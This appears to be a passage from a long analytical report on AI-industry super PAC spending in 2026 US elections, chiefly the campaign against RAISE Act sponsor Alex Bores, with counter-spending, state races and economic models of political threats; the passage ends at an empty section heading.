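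The claims about jobs and innovation were predictions, so nobody could check them in December. The complaint about a patchwork had some basis, because the act as passed by the legislature went further than California's law. It is harder to see how the act would have crushed innovation, since it applied only to the largest AI developers.

The ad used guilt by association in linking Bores to Bankman-Fried, who was already in prison when Bores introduced the act. Josh Vlasto, the network's co-leader, told Scola that the ad was meant to present Bores as an "outlier" and part of a "doomer" movement, and said of Bankman-Fried, "I think I put him in an orange jumpsuit." Bores did have support from that movement, and an ad that stuck to his actual donations would have been fair. In the last quarter of 2025, he raised about $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups, many of which grew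 out of effective altruism, and another $364,000 from employees of major AI companies.

Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on the ad, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026), very little for New York City. At 42 seconds, the ad did not fit a standard 30-second television slot, so it probably ran mostly online. It came out six months before the primary but within weeks of Hochul's decision on the bill, so Think Big may have intended it for Albany at least as much as for voters in Manhattan.

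### The ads on Palantir and ICE

Think Big's next ad, a 30-second spot released in late January 2026, attacked Bores over US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a Palantir customer and the agency that carries out deportations. Think Big claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations". Federal agents had recently killed two people in Minneapolis, and most of the Democrats in the race wanted to abolish ICE. The ad ran on television and online, and Think Big had reported spending $326,000 on it by the time City & State covered the dispute.

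Bores had worked at Palantir while it held a contract with ICE, and for nearly a year and a half he had helped lead the company's partnerships with the federal government. But he said he never worked on the ICE contract and had declined to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he handled. His campaign likewise said that the software in a 2018 database patent that carries his name was for reading the loan records of large banks.

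On this evidence, the ad was misleading. Bores earned his salary at a company that supplied ICE, which voters could reasonably hold against him, but Think Big told them that he built and sold the technology himself. When Bores objected, Vlasto called on him to disclose whether ICE had used any product he worked on, although the ad had already claimed that it had.

Bores said he left Palantir because of its work with ICE, but City & State noted that the controversy over that work began well before he left. Later press reports gave conflicting versions of his exit, which he disputed.

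His campaign sent cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and to the television stations, calling the ad false and defamatory. Stations must carry a candidate's own ads but may refuse an outside group's, so such a letter can get an ad taken off the air. Think Big stood by the ad, and the campaign complained that the group had bought the airtime too late on a Friday for stations to act before the weekend.

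The ad was also awkward for Leading the Future, because one of its backers, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican arm, not to Think Big. That may be accurate, but both committees get money from the same parent group. In early February the network pointed out in another social media ad that Palantir employees were donating to Bores.

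By February 13 Think Big had spent $1,217,294 against Bores since the start of the year, according to a *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) that it filed with the FEC. The latest purchases listed were for digital advertising. Including the December ad, the total was about $1.3 million, with more than four months left before the vote.

### Why the ads changed the subject

"I'm sure they won't come after me on AI," Bores told Scola before the ads came out, "because they're in the wrong." The December ad did attack him on AI, but most of what followed did not.

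The simplest explanation is public opinion. A 2025 Gallup poll found that 80% of Americans supported AI safety even if it meant slower development, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. In an early 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI. An ad attacking Bores for regulating AI companies might have won him votes in a Democratic primary.

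Voters also rank AI low among the issues they care about. It came 29th of 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Even a voter who agreed with Leading the Future about state AI laws would probably have chosen a candidate for some other reason. Deportations, by contrast, were in the news every day. Vlasto told Scola that the group would run whatever campaign was "most effective" in any race it entered.

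Alongside the December ad, Leading the Future spent more than $700,000 promoting Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. The Gober ad praised "American technology investment" without mentioning AI, while CNN (2025) noted that the ad against Bores focused heavily on his support for state regulation.

Adam Billen of Encode AI, which advocates for AI regulation, believed the group used the December ad to tell politicians what had angered it and the ICE ad to show them how it could retaliate. Billen opposes the network, and Vlasto's explanation is enough to account for the ICE ad, but the two explanations are compatible. Once the group had said publicly that it was targeting Bores over the RAISE Act, other legislators would understand the reason for every later ad, even if voters did not.

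### Bores makes the attack his message

Bores admits that the November announcement rattled him at first. He soon decided that it could help him by setting him apart from better-known candidates such as Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a prominent critic of President Trump. On the day of the announcement, he told a workshop in Washington that he appreciated how direct the group was about its motives. "I just basically forward that to my constituents," he said. Common Dreams reported that he also argued the donors were "telling on themselves" if they were afraid of "people who understand their business regulating their business".

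From then on Bores presented the spending as proof that he was effective. He told NOTUS that $100 million was an "insane amount" for anyone to spend on elections but made sense as a venture capital investment, because the returns from controlling AI policy "could be trillions". He also stressed the donors' ties to President Trump, which mattered more than AI policy to many voters in the district. By June he routinely said that he terrified "Trump's megadonors".

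On the eve of the primary, Michigan Public reported that the ads, mailers and texts attacking Bores seemed mainly to have raised his profile. The attacks may also have brought him donations. *Consider Supporting Alex Bores*, a post on a forum for effective altruists by a donor who had given the legal maximum, urged readers to contribute and argued that the AI companies were trying to "destroy him utterly" as a warning to others.

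The Nation (2026) reported that, beyond AI, Bores was in many ways running a conventional progressive campaign, with strong support from organized labor, including the New York State AFL-CIO. His own message was not always exact either. In an article published a week before the vote, he called the RAISE Act "the strongest AI-safety law in the country", which describes the bill the legislature passed better than the weaker version Hochul signed.

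Nu Wexler, a communications consultant who has worked for Google and Facebook, told Scola early on that being a target had made Bores stand out from the other candidates, but that it would still turn out badly for him if the group spent $2 million on ads and he lost. Think Big eventually spent four times that amount.

### Counter-spending

In February 2026, days after Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action, Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, released an ad supporting Bores. It began, "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat," and said they had targeted Bores because he was "the only one who's stood up to them before". Several of Leading the Future's donors are wealthy supporters of President Trump, but the group also has Democratic donors and a Democratic co-leader. Bores was also not the only candidate with a record on AI,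 since Lasher had co-sponsored the same law.

Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million. He set up his own super PAC, You Can Push Back, and said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates". OpenAI says it does not direct Leading the Future. Another super PAC, Dream NYC, began with a large donation from one Anthropic employee.

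The Verge (2026) reports that Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in favor of Bores, and evidence suggesting a connection to Larsen's super PAC. You Can Push Back declined to comment. If the connection is real, people saw paid political messages that looked like the views of ordinary users.

For most of the campaign, the two sides spent similar amounts. By June 9, Think Big had spent nearly $6.5 million against Bores, according to a later report to the FEC (2026), and Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $3.9 million for him, according to its FEC report (2026). Larsen's group and Dream NYC had together added about $2.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, so his supporters had spent almost as much as his opponents. His supporters pulled far ahead only in the last two weeks, when Jobs and Democracy PAC more than tripled its total.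 Early voting began on June 13, so some people voted before much of this money was spent.

Think Big spent about $8.1 million and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $13.1 million, according to final federal filings. Published totals for each side vary somewhat, mainly because they include different groups.

| Group | Position | Amount | Known source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against Bores | $8.1 million | Leading the Future |
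| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | $13.1 million | Public First Action and Public First PAC |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.5 million pledged | Chris Larsen |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | $0.6 million by early June | At first, one Anthropic employee |
| A super PAC supporting Lasher | For Lasher | $10 million | Michael Bloomberg |

Bores therefore had more AI money behind him than against him. His rivals noticed that this weakened his claim to be standing up to the industry.

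### "Bought and sold"

The candidates debated on the local television station PIX11 on June 4. Within moments, Lasher accused Bores of telling voters "half the story" by talking about the AI company trying to defeat him, but not about Anthropic or the "crypto billionaire" trying to elect him. Schlossberg called Bores's approach to AI regulation "a dream come true" for technology companies. Bores replied, "With friends like these, who needs Republicans?"

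*A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist* (Izaguirre, 2026) describes a commercial break in which three of the five ads were about Bores. In one, Think Big claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. The other two supported him. One used a robotic voice that introduced itself as the AI super PAC "designed to destroy Alex Bores", and the other presented him as a champion of the working class.

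Think Big's ad had some factual basis, because Bores did have very large corporate-linked support. But "bought" implies that the money changed his position, which is unlikely because the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and Public First did not exist until November. His supporters paid to elect someone who already agreed with them, just as Leading the Future does when it supports candidates who favor light regulation. The charge was also odd because AI investors and executives fund Think Big.

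Bores answered that the contest was between ideologies, not "one company versus another". Carson, of Public First, similarly told Brown and colleagues that "two philosophical movements" were fighting, both with wealthy supporters, and that the network had raised $30 million from non-governmental organizations before Anthropic gave it anything. Schlossberg called the contest "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Both descriptions are partly true, though both companies say they did not pay for the ads.

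Think Big kept running television ads and sending direct mail against Bores until the end of the campaign. On June 15 alone, it reported spending $70,738 on mailers against him, according to Citation Needed, which compiles the federal filings.

### What the polls showed

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, said after the primary that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. This is plausible for a second-term Assembly member running against a member of the Kennedy family, but Calvin has an interest in saying the attack failed.

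The first detailed survey came after the ads had begun. GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026) reports a poll of 500 likely voters, begun in late February for George Conway's campaign. Bores had 11%, level with Lasher and well behind Schlossberg. Campaigns tend to publish polls that suit them, but Conway had no obvious reason to understate Bores's support in particular.

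By mid-May Bores had almost doubled his support and was close behind Lasher in an Emerson College poll, according to amNewYork's *Poll on NY-10 Congress primary has Lander leading Goldman by wide margin* (2026). A June poll by Siena College for AARP gave Lasher a larger lead but covered only voters aged 50 and over.

| Poll | Lasher | Bores | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
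| GQR for Conway, February 25 to March 2 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| Emerson College, May 16–17 | 22% | 20% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| Siena College for AARP, June (aged 50 and over) | 32% | 21% | 9% | 13% | 21% |
| Result, June 23 | 39% | 35% | 11% | 6% | |

Bores gained in the polls while Think Big was attacking him, but the polls cannot show that the attacks caused the gain. Lasher rose just as fast between March and May without facing a comparable campaign. Bores and Lasher were both sitting legislators who became better known as the vote approached, while Schlossberg's early lead probably owed much to his family name.

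### Lasher's victory

Lasher won on June 23 with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. He had advantages unrelated to AI. He had once worked for Nadler, who endorsed him on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D)* (2026). Governor Hochul, another former employer, also supported him, as did former mayor Michael Bloomberg, whose $10 million was more than Think Big spent on the whole race. Lasher's base was the Upper West Side, and Bores's was the Upper East Side. When redistricting put Nadler in the same 2022 primary as a congresswoman from the Upper East Side, the Upper West Side helped Nadler win.

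The four-point margin cannot by itself show whether the AI money decided the race, because so many other factors influenced it. Calvin argued that a backlash against the ads had brought Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". He also thought it significant that Leading the Future did not celebrate. When asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who favor a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

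The network had good reason for restraint, because Lasher, the winner, held a position on AI close to that of Bores, whom it had spent $8.1 million to defeat. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centers. Carson had said before the vote that Public First wanted Bores but was comfortable with Lasher: "We win either way." That makes it harder to explain why his network then spent so heavily on the race. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation.

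In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan*. He won the general election in November.

Bores conceded the same night. According to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, he told supporters that he "didn't get in this race to make a point about AI" but that some of the most powerful people on the planet had decided to make an example of him.

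### Who Decides

On September 15, 2026, Bores and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, launched a nonprofit called Who Decides. It had already raised $10 million and planned to raise another $20 million in 2027, ahead of the 2028 elections, according to Gioino's *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (2026).

The group will work in 11 battleground states, mainly through organizations that are already active there and that Democrats trust. Bores wants to help them develop their own positions on AI and agree on what he calls "a shared floor of an agenda". He thinks the time to do this is limited. He told Gioino that most voters already have an answer in mind on an established issue such as Medicare, but that on AI even the questions are "up for grabs".

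Bores said he wished he had the money to match Leading the Future but was not trying to outspend it. His approach is modeled on the coalition behind the RAISE Act, which brought together 55 organizations with concerns ranging from AI policy to chatbots in schools.

Politicians still seem interested in talking to Bores after his defeat. He said seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary. Another 16 members of Congress had done so in the previous week, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the dangers of AI. All of them were Democrats, though Bores said he would talk to anyone.

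## Spending on state elections and other bill sponsors

AI groups spent little opposing candidates other than Bores. By the end of June 2026, the two largest networks had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates for Congress, according to CNBC. According to Citation Needed's breakdown of federal filings up to early July, Leading the Future had spent about $16.5 million supporting candidates and $8 million opposing them, with essentially all of the $8 million spent against Bores. Public First's committees had spent $20.8 million, all but $98,000 of it on support.

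That $98,000 was spent against Briscoe Cain, a Republican state representative in Texas who was running for Congress. Cain lost the runoff to Alexandra Mealer, Public First's preferred candidate, and a Democrat won the seat in November, according to Transformer. The anonymous tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that Jobs and Democracy PAC disclosed spending $1 million against Jesse Jackson Jr., a House candidate in Illinois whom Think Big was supporting, but amended every item in its filings to zero in March.

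Federal filings do not cover candidates for state office, whose records are spread across fifty state systems. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) put the AI money in state races at more than $20 million by August, mostly from Meta and Google. The figure comes from the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies. The group had also collected more than 175 ads for federal and state candidates, and most of the ads did not discuss AI.

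### Meta and Google in state races

Meta's spending on state elections started in Texas. In February 2026 the company gave $1.365 million to Forge the Future, its Republican committee, which spent more than $1.2 million on ads, mail and voter outreach before the March 3 primary, according to Texas Scorecard. About $495,000 of that supported Kelly Hancock, who was running for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. Most of the rest supported Republicans running for the legislature, including several for the state Senate.

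The ad for Hancock praised his efforts to keep taxes low and did not mention AI or data centers, according to a Houston Chronicle story reposted on the blog The Weaker Party (2026). Hancock lost badly to Don Huffines, a former state senator. Governor Greg Abbott, who had appointed Hancock as acting comptroller, spent millions of dollars on the race, and polls had shown Huffines well ahead for weeks (Click2Houston (2026)). Meta's half a million dollars was a small part of the spending in support of Hancock.

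This race is hard to connect to AI safety bills. A comptroller doesn't write laws, and Huffines left the state Senate in 2019, before states took up the subject. But the comptroller's office administers the Texas sales tax exemption for data centers, and Meta owns data center campuses in the state. The Texas Tribune reports that the leaders of both chambers have made data centers a priority for the 2027 session. Data centers seem a more likely reason for Meta's interest in Texas than the regulation of frontier models.

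In Illinois, Meta's Democratic committee, Making Our Tomorrow, spent about $750,000 on four state legislative primaries, and its candidates lost three of them, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*. Paul Kendrick, its only winning candidate, was nominated for a seat in Chicago. The committee bought digital ads, mailers and voter contact in rounds of roughly $50,000 to $65,000, each spread over all four races. It spent an average of less than $200,000 per race, about a fortieth of what Think Big spent against Bores.

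One of the losers was Jaime Andrade, a Chicago Democrat who had served in the state House for thirteen years. He lost to Miguel Alvelo-Rivera, a workers' rights advocate. Local 1600 (2026), a union whose members knocked on doors for Alvelo-Rivera, counted more than $2 million in outside spending for Andrade from Meta, the betting company DraftKings and the investor Michael Sacks. Meta's share must have been well under half, since its committee spent about $750,000 on all four races. Alvelo-Rivera was not a legislator, so Meta could not have been opposing him for sponsoring an AI bill.

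Texas and Illinois together account for about $2 million, or a tenth of the Tech Oversight Project's total. Much of the rest probably went to California, although the total may include money that committees had raised but not yet spent. Meta and Google jointly created California Leads, a $10 million super PAC that supports candidates for the state legislature. Google is not among the known donors to Leading the Future or Public First, so California Leads is the clearest example of its involvement in the political dispute over AI regulation.

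Neither Jenkins nor KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) names a candidate whom California Leads supported, so it is unclear who won with its help or whether any of them ran against the sponsor of an AI bill. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* listed Meta's own California committee as dormant in June, but that tracker uses only federal, Texas and Illinois filings. It could list a committee as dormant even if the committee had spent its whole budget on California legislative races.

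### Governors and endorsed legislators

AI groups have also spent money on races for governor, since governors can veto a bill or bargain over its text. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, a congressman and the frontrunner in Florida's Republican primary for governor. Public First also ran ads for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws, according to Jenkins. Donalds had signaled support for an AI "bill of rights" that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had failed to get through the legislature.

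Oddly, two networks with opposing aims supported the same candidate. It seems more likely that both wanted a good relationship with the probable next governor than that one of them misjudged Donalds.

In Kansas, Leading the Future spent $800,000 supporting state Senate president Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor in August. Public First endorsed Senator Marsha Blackburn for governor of Tennessee and paid for a six-figure issue ad. Blackburn had protected state legislators' power to regulate AI by proposing the amendment that removed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill.

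Leading the Future has also endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures in Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. Zac Moffatt, the network's co-leader, said in April that "states play a critical role in getting this right". But Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the network, told Jenkins that AI policy belongs at the federal level, because protecting people while encouraging innovation is very difficult "on a state-by-state basis". The network may support these candidates partly because it expects them not to pass state AI bills.

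Build American AI, the network's dark money group, supports the endorsed candidates through "paid awareness campaigns." These are issue ads, so state election filings do not show what they cost. A legislator running against one of these candidates could see the ads on television and have no way to find out how much the group had spent.

### When support for one candidate hurts another

Most of this spending fits what Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune: "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits." Donors help elect candidates who already agree with them and benefit later from those candidates' votes on bills. If the candidate loses, the money is wasted.

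A donor can benefit from defeating a legislator even if the replacement is no better for the donor. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million to defeat one supporter of the RAISE Act, and another supporter, Micah Lasher, won instead. The spending makes little sense as a way to gain a vote in Congress, but it could still make other legislators more careful. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy group at New York University, told the Tribune that policymakers who see an industry spend heavily "may be afraid of making them angry".

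In a two-person race, spending to support a sponsor's opponent can hurt the sponsor as much as spending the same amount on attacks, because any voter the sponsor loses goes to the opponent. In a field of eight, a candidate the donor supports takes votes from everyone, and only some of those votes come from the sponsor. A donor who wants to stop one person in a crowded primary therefore does better to attack that person directly, as Think Big did in Manhattan.

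The effect of this spending on other legislators depends on whether they know the reason for it. Leading the Future announced that it was targeting Bores because of the RAISE Act. But when an ad only praises a candidate's record on taxes, a defeated sponsor's colleagues may never connect it with an AI bill.

Totals of "opposition" spending can miss some spending that hurts sponsors, because the filings record money for a sponsor's opponent as support. Finding that spending requires checking whom each favored candidate ran against. Neither Huffines in Texas nor Alvelo-Rivera in Illinois had sponsored an AI safety bill. The other opponents of Meta's candidates are less well documented, so one of them may have sponsored one.

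### Scott Wiener's election to Congress

Wiener was at least as natural a target as Bores, because he had written a stricter bill than the RAISE Act and then the first law of its kind. He ran for the San Francisco congressional seat held by former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. His first serious rival was Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Mission Local reported that the large crowd at Chakrabarti's campaign launch in October 2025 prompted Wiener to enter the race before Pelosi had said she would retire.

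The known AI money supported Wiener. Public First Action gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC supporting him. Abundant Future's other backers included Chris Larsen, the cryptocurrency billionaire who also paid for ads supporting Bores, and Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator. By mid-May Abundant Future had spent $621,000 opposing Chakrabarti, and Legis1 reports that attacks on him took up much of its budget. Public First had promised to support officials who back AI safeguards, and here it did so by helping to fund attacks on a sponsor's opponent through a group whose name did not mention AI.

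In California's primaries, the top two candidates advance to the November election regardless of party. In June, Wiener won 41% of the vote and Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, won 30%. Chakrabarti came third with 18%, despite spending at least $8.8 million. He then endorsed Chan and gave her some of his canvassers and money. Pelosi also endorsed Chan.

In October Public First Action reportedly put another $3 million behind Wiener. Zhou (2026) wrote in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* that this payment alone might exceed everything Chan's campaign had received, excluding independent expenditures. Zhou and Gilman (2026) later counted at least $18 million spent to back Wiener and $5 million to back Chan in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*. Public First Action's $3.5 million in all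 would be about a fifth of the Wiener total.

San Francisco reporters often described the group as funded by Anthropic. That is true of its budget but may mislead readers about this race, because the money came from other donors if Public First Action kept to Anthropic's condition that its gifts not be used to influence elections. Gazetteer SF also had to clarify that the $500,000 went to a super PAC supporting Wiener rather than to his campaign.

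Wiener won in November and Chan conceded, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). The AI money can explain only part of the result, because Wiener was already eleven points ahead in June, before Public First Action spent $3 million, and had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for nearly a decade.

Wiener and Chan both wanted to regulate AI but disagreed about how, according to *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026). Chan had called herself "skeptical" about AI and wanted to limit the jobs lost to it.

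No federal filing up to early July shows Leading the Future spending against Wiener. The network has not explained why, but his strength as a candidate is probably the main reason. Wiener led his primary comfortably, and an expensive failure against the author of SB 1047 would have embarrassed the network. Defeating him would also have given the seat to another Democrat who wanted to restrain the industry, although the same was true in Manhattan, where Think Big spent money anyway.

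Wiener will join a Democratic majority that appears ready to regulate AI comprehensively. But Pho (2026) cautions in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick* that a first-term member may have limited influence over what the majority writes.

### Doug Fiefia's election to the Utah Senate

Doug Fiefia, a Republican, worked in sales at Google and later managed a team that helped companies use its early AI model. In his first term in the Utah House he sponsored HB 286, which would have required AI companies to disclose risks publicly, adopt child safety protocols and protect whistleblowers. A House committee passed the bill unanimously, but it died soon after the White House objected. Fiefia then ran for the state Senate and campaigned mainly on AI. In April he acknowledged to a group of Republican activists that he might seem to talk only about AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's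 *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026).

His opponent in the Republican primary, Senator Dan McCay, was glad that the bill had failed. McCay said it would have "driven Utah out of the AI innovation business" and said he was "very skeptical of anyone trying to scare society into regulations". Voters had a much clearer choice than in Manhattan or San Francisco. An AI group could have removed a sponsor and kept a reliable ally in office through a single state legislative primary, where advertising costs far less than in New York.

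There is no record of an AI super PAC trying to influence Fiefia's race, though these groups were active in Utah that month. KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* reports more than $1.3 million in spending on the state's congressional primaries and does not mention Fiefia's race. Defending Our Values, Public First's Republican arm, had spent nearly $880,000 supporting Representative Celeste Maloy. Think Big had reserved $450,000 in television time for Ben McAdams, a Democrat, and its spending on him had reached $1.13 million by June 19.

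These reports may have missed spending on McCay's behalf. The national trackers do not collect Utah's state filings, and Leading the Future's 18 endorsed legislative candidates include some in Utah, whom Jenkins does not name. An issue campaign by Build American AI would not appear in the filings anyway. But the networks' visible priorities were in Congress, which makes sense if preemption is the main issue. One federal law could block bills like Fiefia's in every state, so a seat in Congress matters more to either side than one in Utah's legislature.

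Fiefia campaigned against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, according to Axios, and won the June primary decisively. His victory suggests that Republican primary voters will accept a candidate who wants to regulate AI and defies President Trump's administration over it. It is little evidence of whether such a candidate could win against several million dollars in attack ads, because he does not appear to have faced any.

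In November Fiefia led his Democratic opponent, A. Dane Anderson, by about 55% to 45% in preliminary results, according to KSL's *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol*. More than a dozen Republican legislators in Utah, including the Senate majority leader, trailed Democratic challengers in the early count, according to KSL's *Top Utah Senate leader, other lawmakers trail challengers on big night*. Fiefia had told Axios after the primary that he would keep working on AI in the Senate: "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't."

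### Other sponsors

The RAISE Act had other supporters whom AI groups could have attacked. Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, sponsored it in the state Senate, where every seat was on the ballot in 2026. No spending by AI groups for or against Gounardes has come to light, though any would appear in New York's state filings. KERA News noted that Lasher, a co-sponsor in the Assembly who was running against Bores in the same primary, did not attract similar attacks. If anything, the ads against Bores helped Lasher.

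These cases suggest that sponsoring a bill was not enough to make someone a target. Bores was the Assembly sponsor, had pushed for the tougher version, and was running for an open seat in Congress in a crowded field. One attack is too little evidence to tell which of these mattered most to Leading the Future.

The closest parallel to the Bores campaign was the crypto industry's spending against La Shawn Ford, an Illinois state representative who had supported bills to regulate both AI and crypto. When Ford ran for an open House seat in Chicago, the industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent nearly $2.5 million in opposition, but Ford won the Democratic primary (Fortune (2026)). Fairshake shares a spokesman and a major donor with Leading the Future, but its purpose is to defend crypto companies, so Ford's record on crypto is a more likely reason for the spending than the AI bills.

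In the table below, "none found" is weaker evidence of no spending for Gounardes and Fiefia than for the candidates for Congress, because the national trackers do not cover state filings in New York or Utah.

| Legislator | Record on AI bills | Office sought in 2026 | AI money for | AI money against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D) | Sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly | US House, Manhattan | Nearly $19 million, according to Jenkins | $8.1 million | Lost the primary |
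| Micah Lasher (D) | Co-sponsored the RAISE Act | US House, Manhattan | None found | None found | Won the primary and the general election |
| Andrew Gounardes (D) | Sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Senate | New York Senate (incumbent) | None found | None found | Not established |
| Scott Wiener (D) | Sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 in California | US House, San Francisco | $3.5 million from Public First Action, including $500,000 through Abundant Future | None found | Won the general election |
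| Doug Fiefia (R) | Sponsored HB 286 in Utah | Utah Senate | None found | None found | Won the primary; led the general election by about 10 points in preliminary results |
| La Shawn Ford (D) | Supported AI and crypto bills in Illinois | US House, Chicago | None found | None found, but nearly $2.5 million from the crypto industry | Won the primary |

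## How the threat of spending can deter a sponsor

Of the legislators known to have sponsored AI safety bills, only Alex Bores faced a large attack from an AI group. If the money has changed what other sponsors do, it has probably done so through fear, since no group ran ads against most of them. Economists have modeled this kind of influence for more than twenty years, and their work explains how one expensive campaign, or even money that a group never spends, could affect many legislators.

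### Why small sums can hide large influence

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) argues that much of an industry's influence over a politician comes from the threat of giving money to an opponent. This would help explain why industries seem to get a great deal from politicians for very little money. Federal price supports and trade protection were worth more than $1 billion to American sugar producers in 1998, for example, but the industry gave only $2.8 million in political contributions over that two-year election cycle. Some researchers had concluded instead that contributions are small because they don't buy much.

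Their model has two candidates, who care only about winning, and one interest group, which cares about a single policy and not about who wins. Voters dislike the policy, but campaign money can sway them. The deciding voter chooses candidate A when

b + ε + W(A) − W(B) + m(A) − m(B) > 0

Here b is the voter's existing lean toward A, and ε is luck. W is the voter's opinion of the favors each candidate has promised the group, and m is the money supporting each candidate. Only the difference in money matters, so giving a dollar to B hurts A as much as taking a dollar from A. The group announces in advance what it will pay each candidate, depending on what both promise, and is assumed to keep its word.

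Suppose the group offers the stronger candidate $2,000 for her support and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. Refusing would cost her $2,000 and hand her opponent $10,000, so the offer and threat together influence her as much as a simple gift of $12,000 would. The weaker candidate is also under pressure, because if he refuses, the group will give his rival $10,000 instead of $2,000, a difference of $8,000. If the stronger candidate accepts, public records would show only the $2,000. In a close race, the group does best to threaten both candidates and pay neither, which would leave no payment in the records.

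The same reserve can threaten many politicians at once. The sugar industry's PACs had $800,000 left over. If each of the 435 House winners feared that all of it might go to an opponent, the threats would total $348 million. Legal contribution limits reduce that to $48 million, still 40 times what those PACs gave to House candidates. Super PACs face no such limits. Chamon and Kaplan concluded that *Citizens United* must have increased interest groups' influence, even if some large groups now spend less because a threat is enough.

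A test of the theory used contributions to House candidates from 1984 to 1990. PACs that divided their money between the parties almost never gave to both candidates in the same race. Even in the closest races, only 7.4% of their money overlapped in this way, while standard models predict close to 100%. As the theory predicts, these PACs also gave more to candidates who won easily than to those in close races, about $182,000 on average against $133,000. A group that only wanted access to likely winners would also favor safe candidates, but it would have more reason to give to both sides of a close race.

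The test is indirect because it examines gifts, not threats, and Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge that explicit threats are hard to document. Their model also leaves out important features of the Bores campaign. It does not cover primaries, and it has only one interest group, so nobody can promise counter-spending. That group never has to carry out a threat, whereas Leading the Future did.

### Why punish a legislator who has already passed the bill

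*Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models groups that use only threats. In the model, the best policy changes with circumstances, and an official who wants to be reelected will always choose it if left alone. When a group can harass the official, the official chooses it only in some circumstances. Honest and capable leaders may then adopt bad policies without anyone paying them. This result is theoretical. It implies that voters may do better to ignore some attacks on a politician's personal life, because officials have less reason to fear attacks that voters ignore.

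*Capture by Threat* assumes that officials believe the threats. But a group carries out a threat only after the official has refused, and doing so costs money. The legislature passed the RAISE Act five months before Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores, so the campaign could not undo his vote.

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005), in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available*, explained why a group might punish an official even at a loss. In their model, a group deals with a series of officials. Some groups are "tough" and always punish a refusal, while others are "weak" and would rather save the money. Officials see how the group treated everyone before them but cannot tell which type it is. If a weak group lets one refusal pass, it reveals its type and later officials stop fearing it, so it has good reason to punish early refusals.

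In one of the paper's illustrations, a group faces ten officials in turn, each of whom would want a payment of 3 to cooperate without a threat. Punishing an official costs the group 1 and the official 1.3. The group is certain to punish a refusal by any of the first six, so each of them settles for 1.7. With fewer officials left, the group has less to gain from its reputation, so it becomes less likely to punish and has to pay more. One application in the paper is an industry lobby that asks officials in different regions to approve the same harmful project, which resembles a national network facing bill sponsors in several states.

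Ordinary officials in this model always give in, and the group punishes only the few who would refuse on any terms. If the AI industry's threat worked very well, the public record might show one attack on an unusually stubborn sponsor and silence from other legislators. But the record could look much the same if the threat did not work and Leading the Future chose Bores for reasons specific to his election.

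### A worked example

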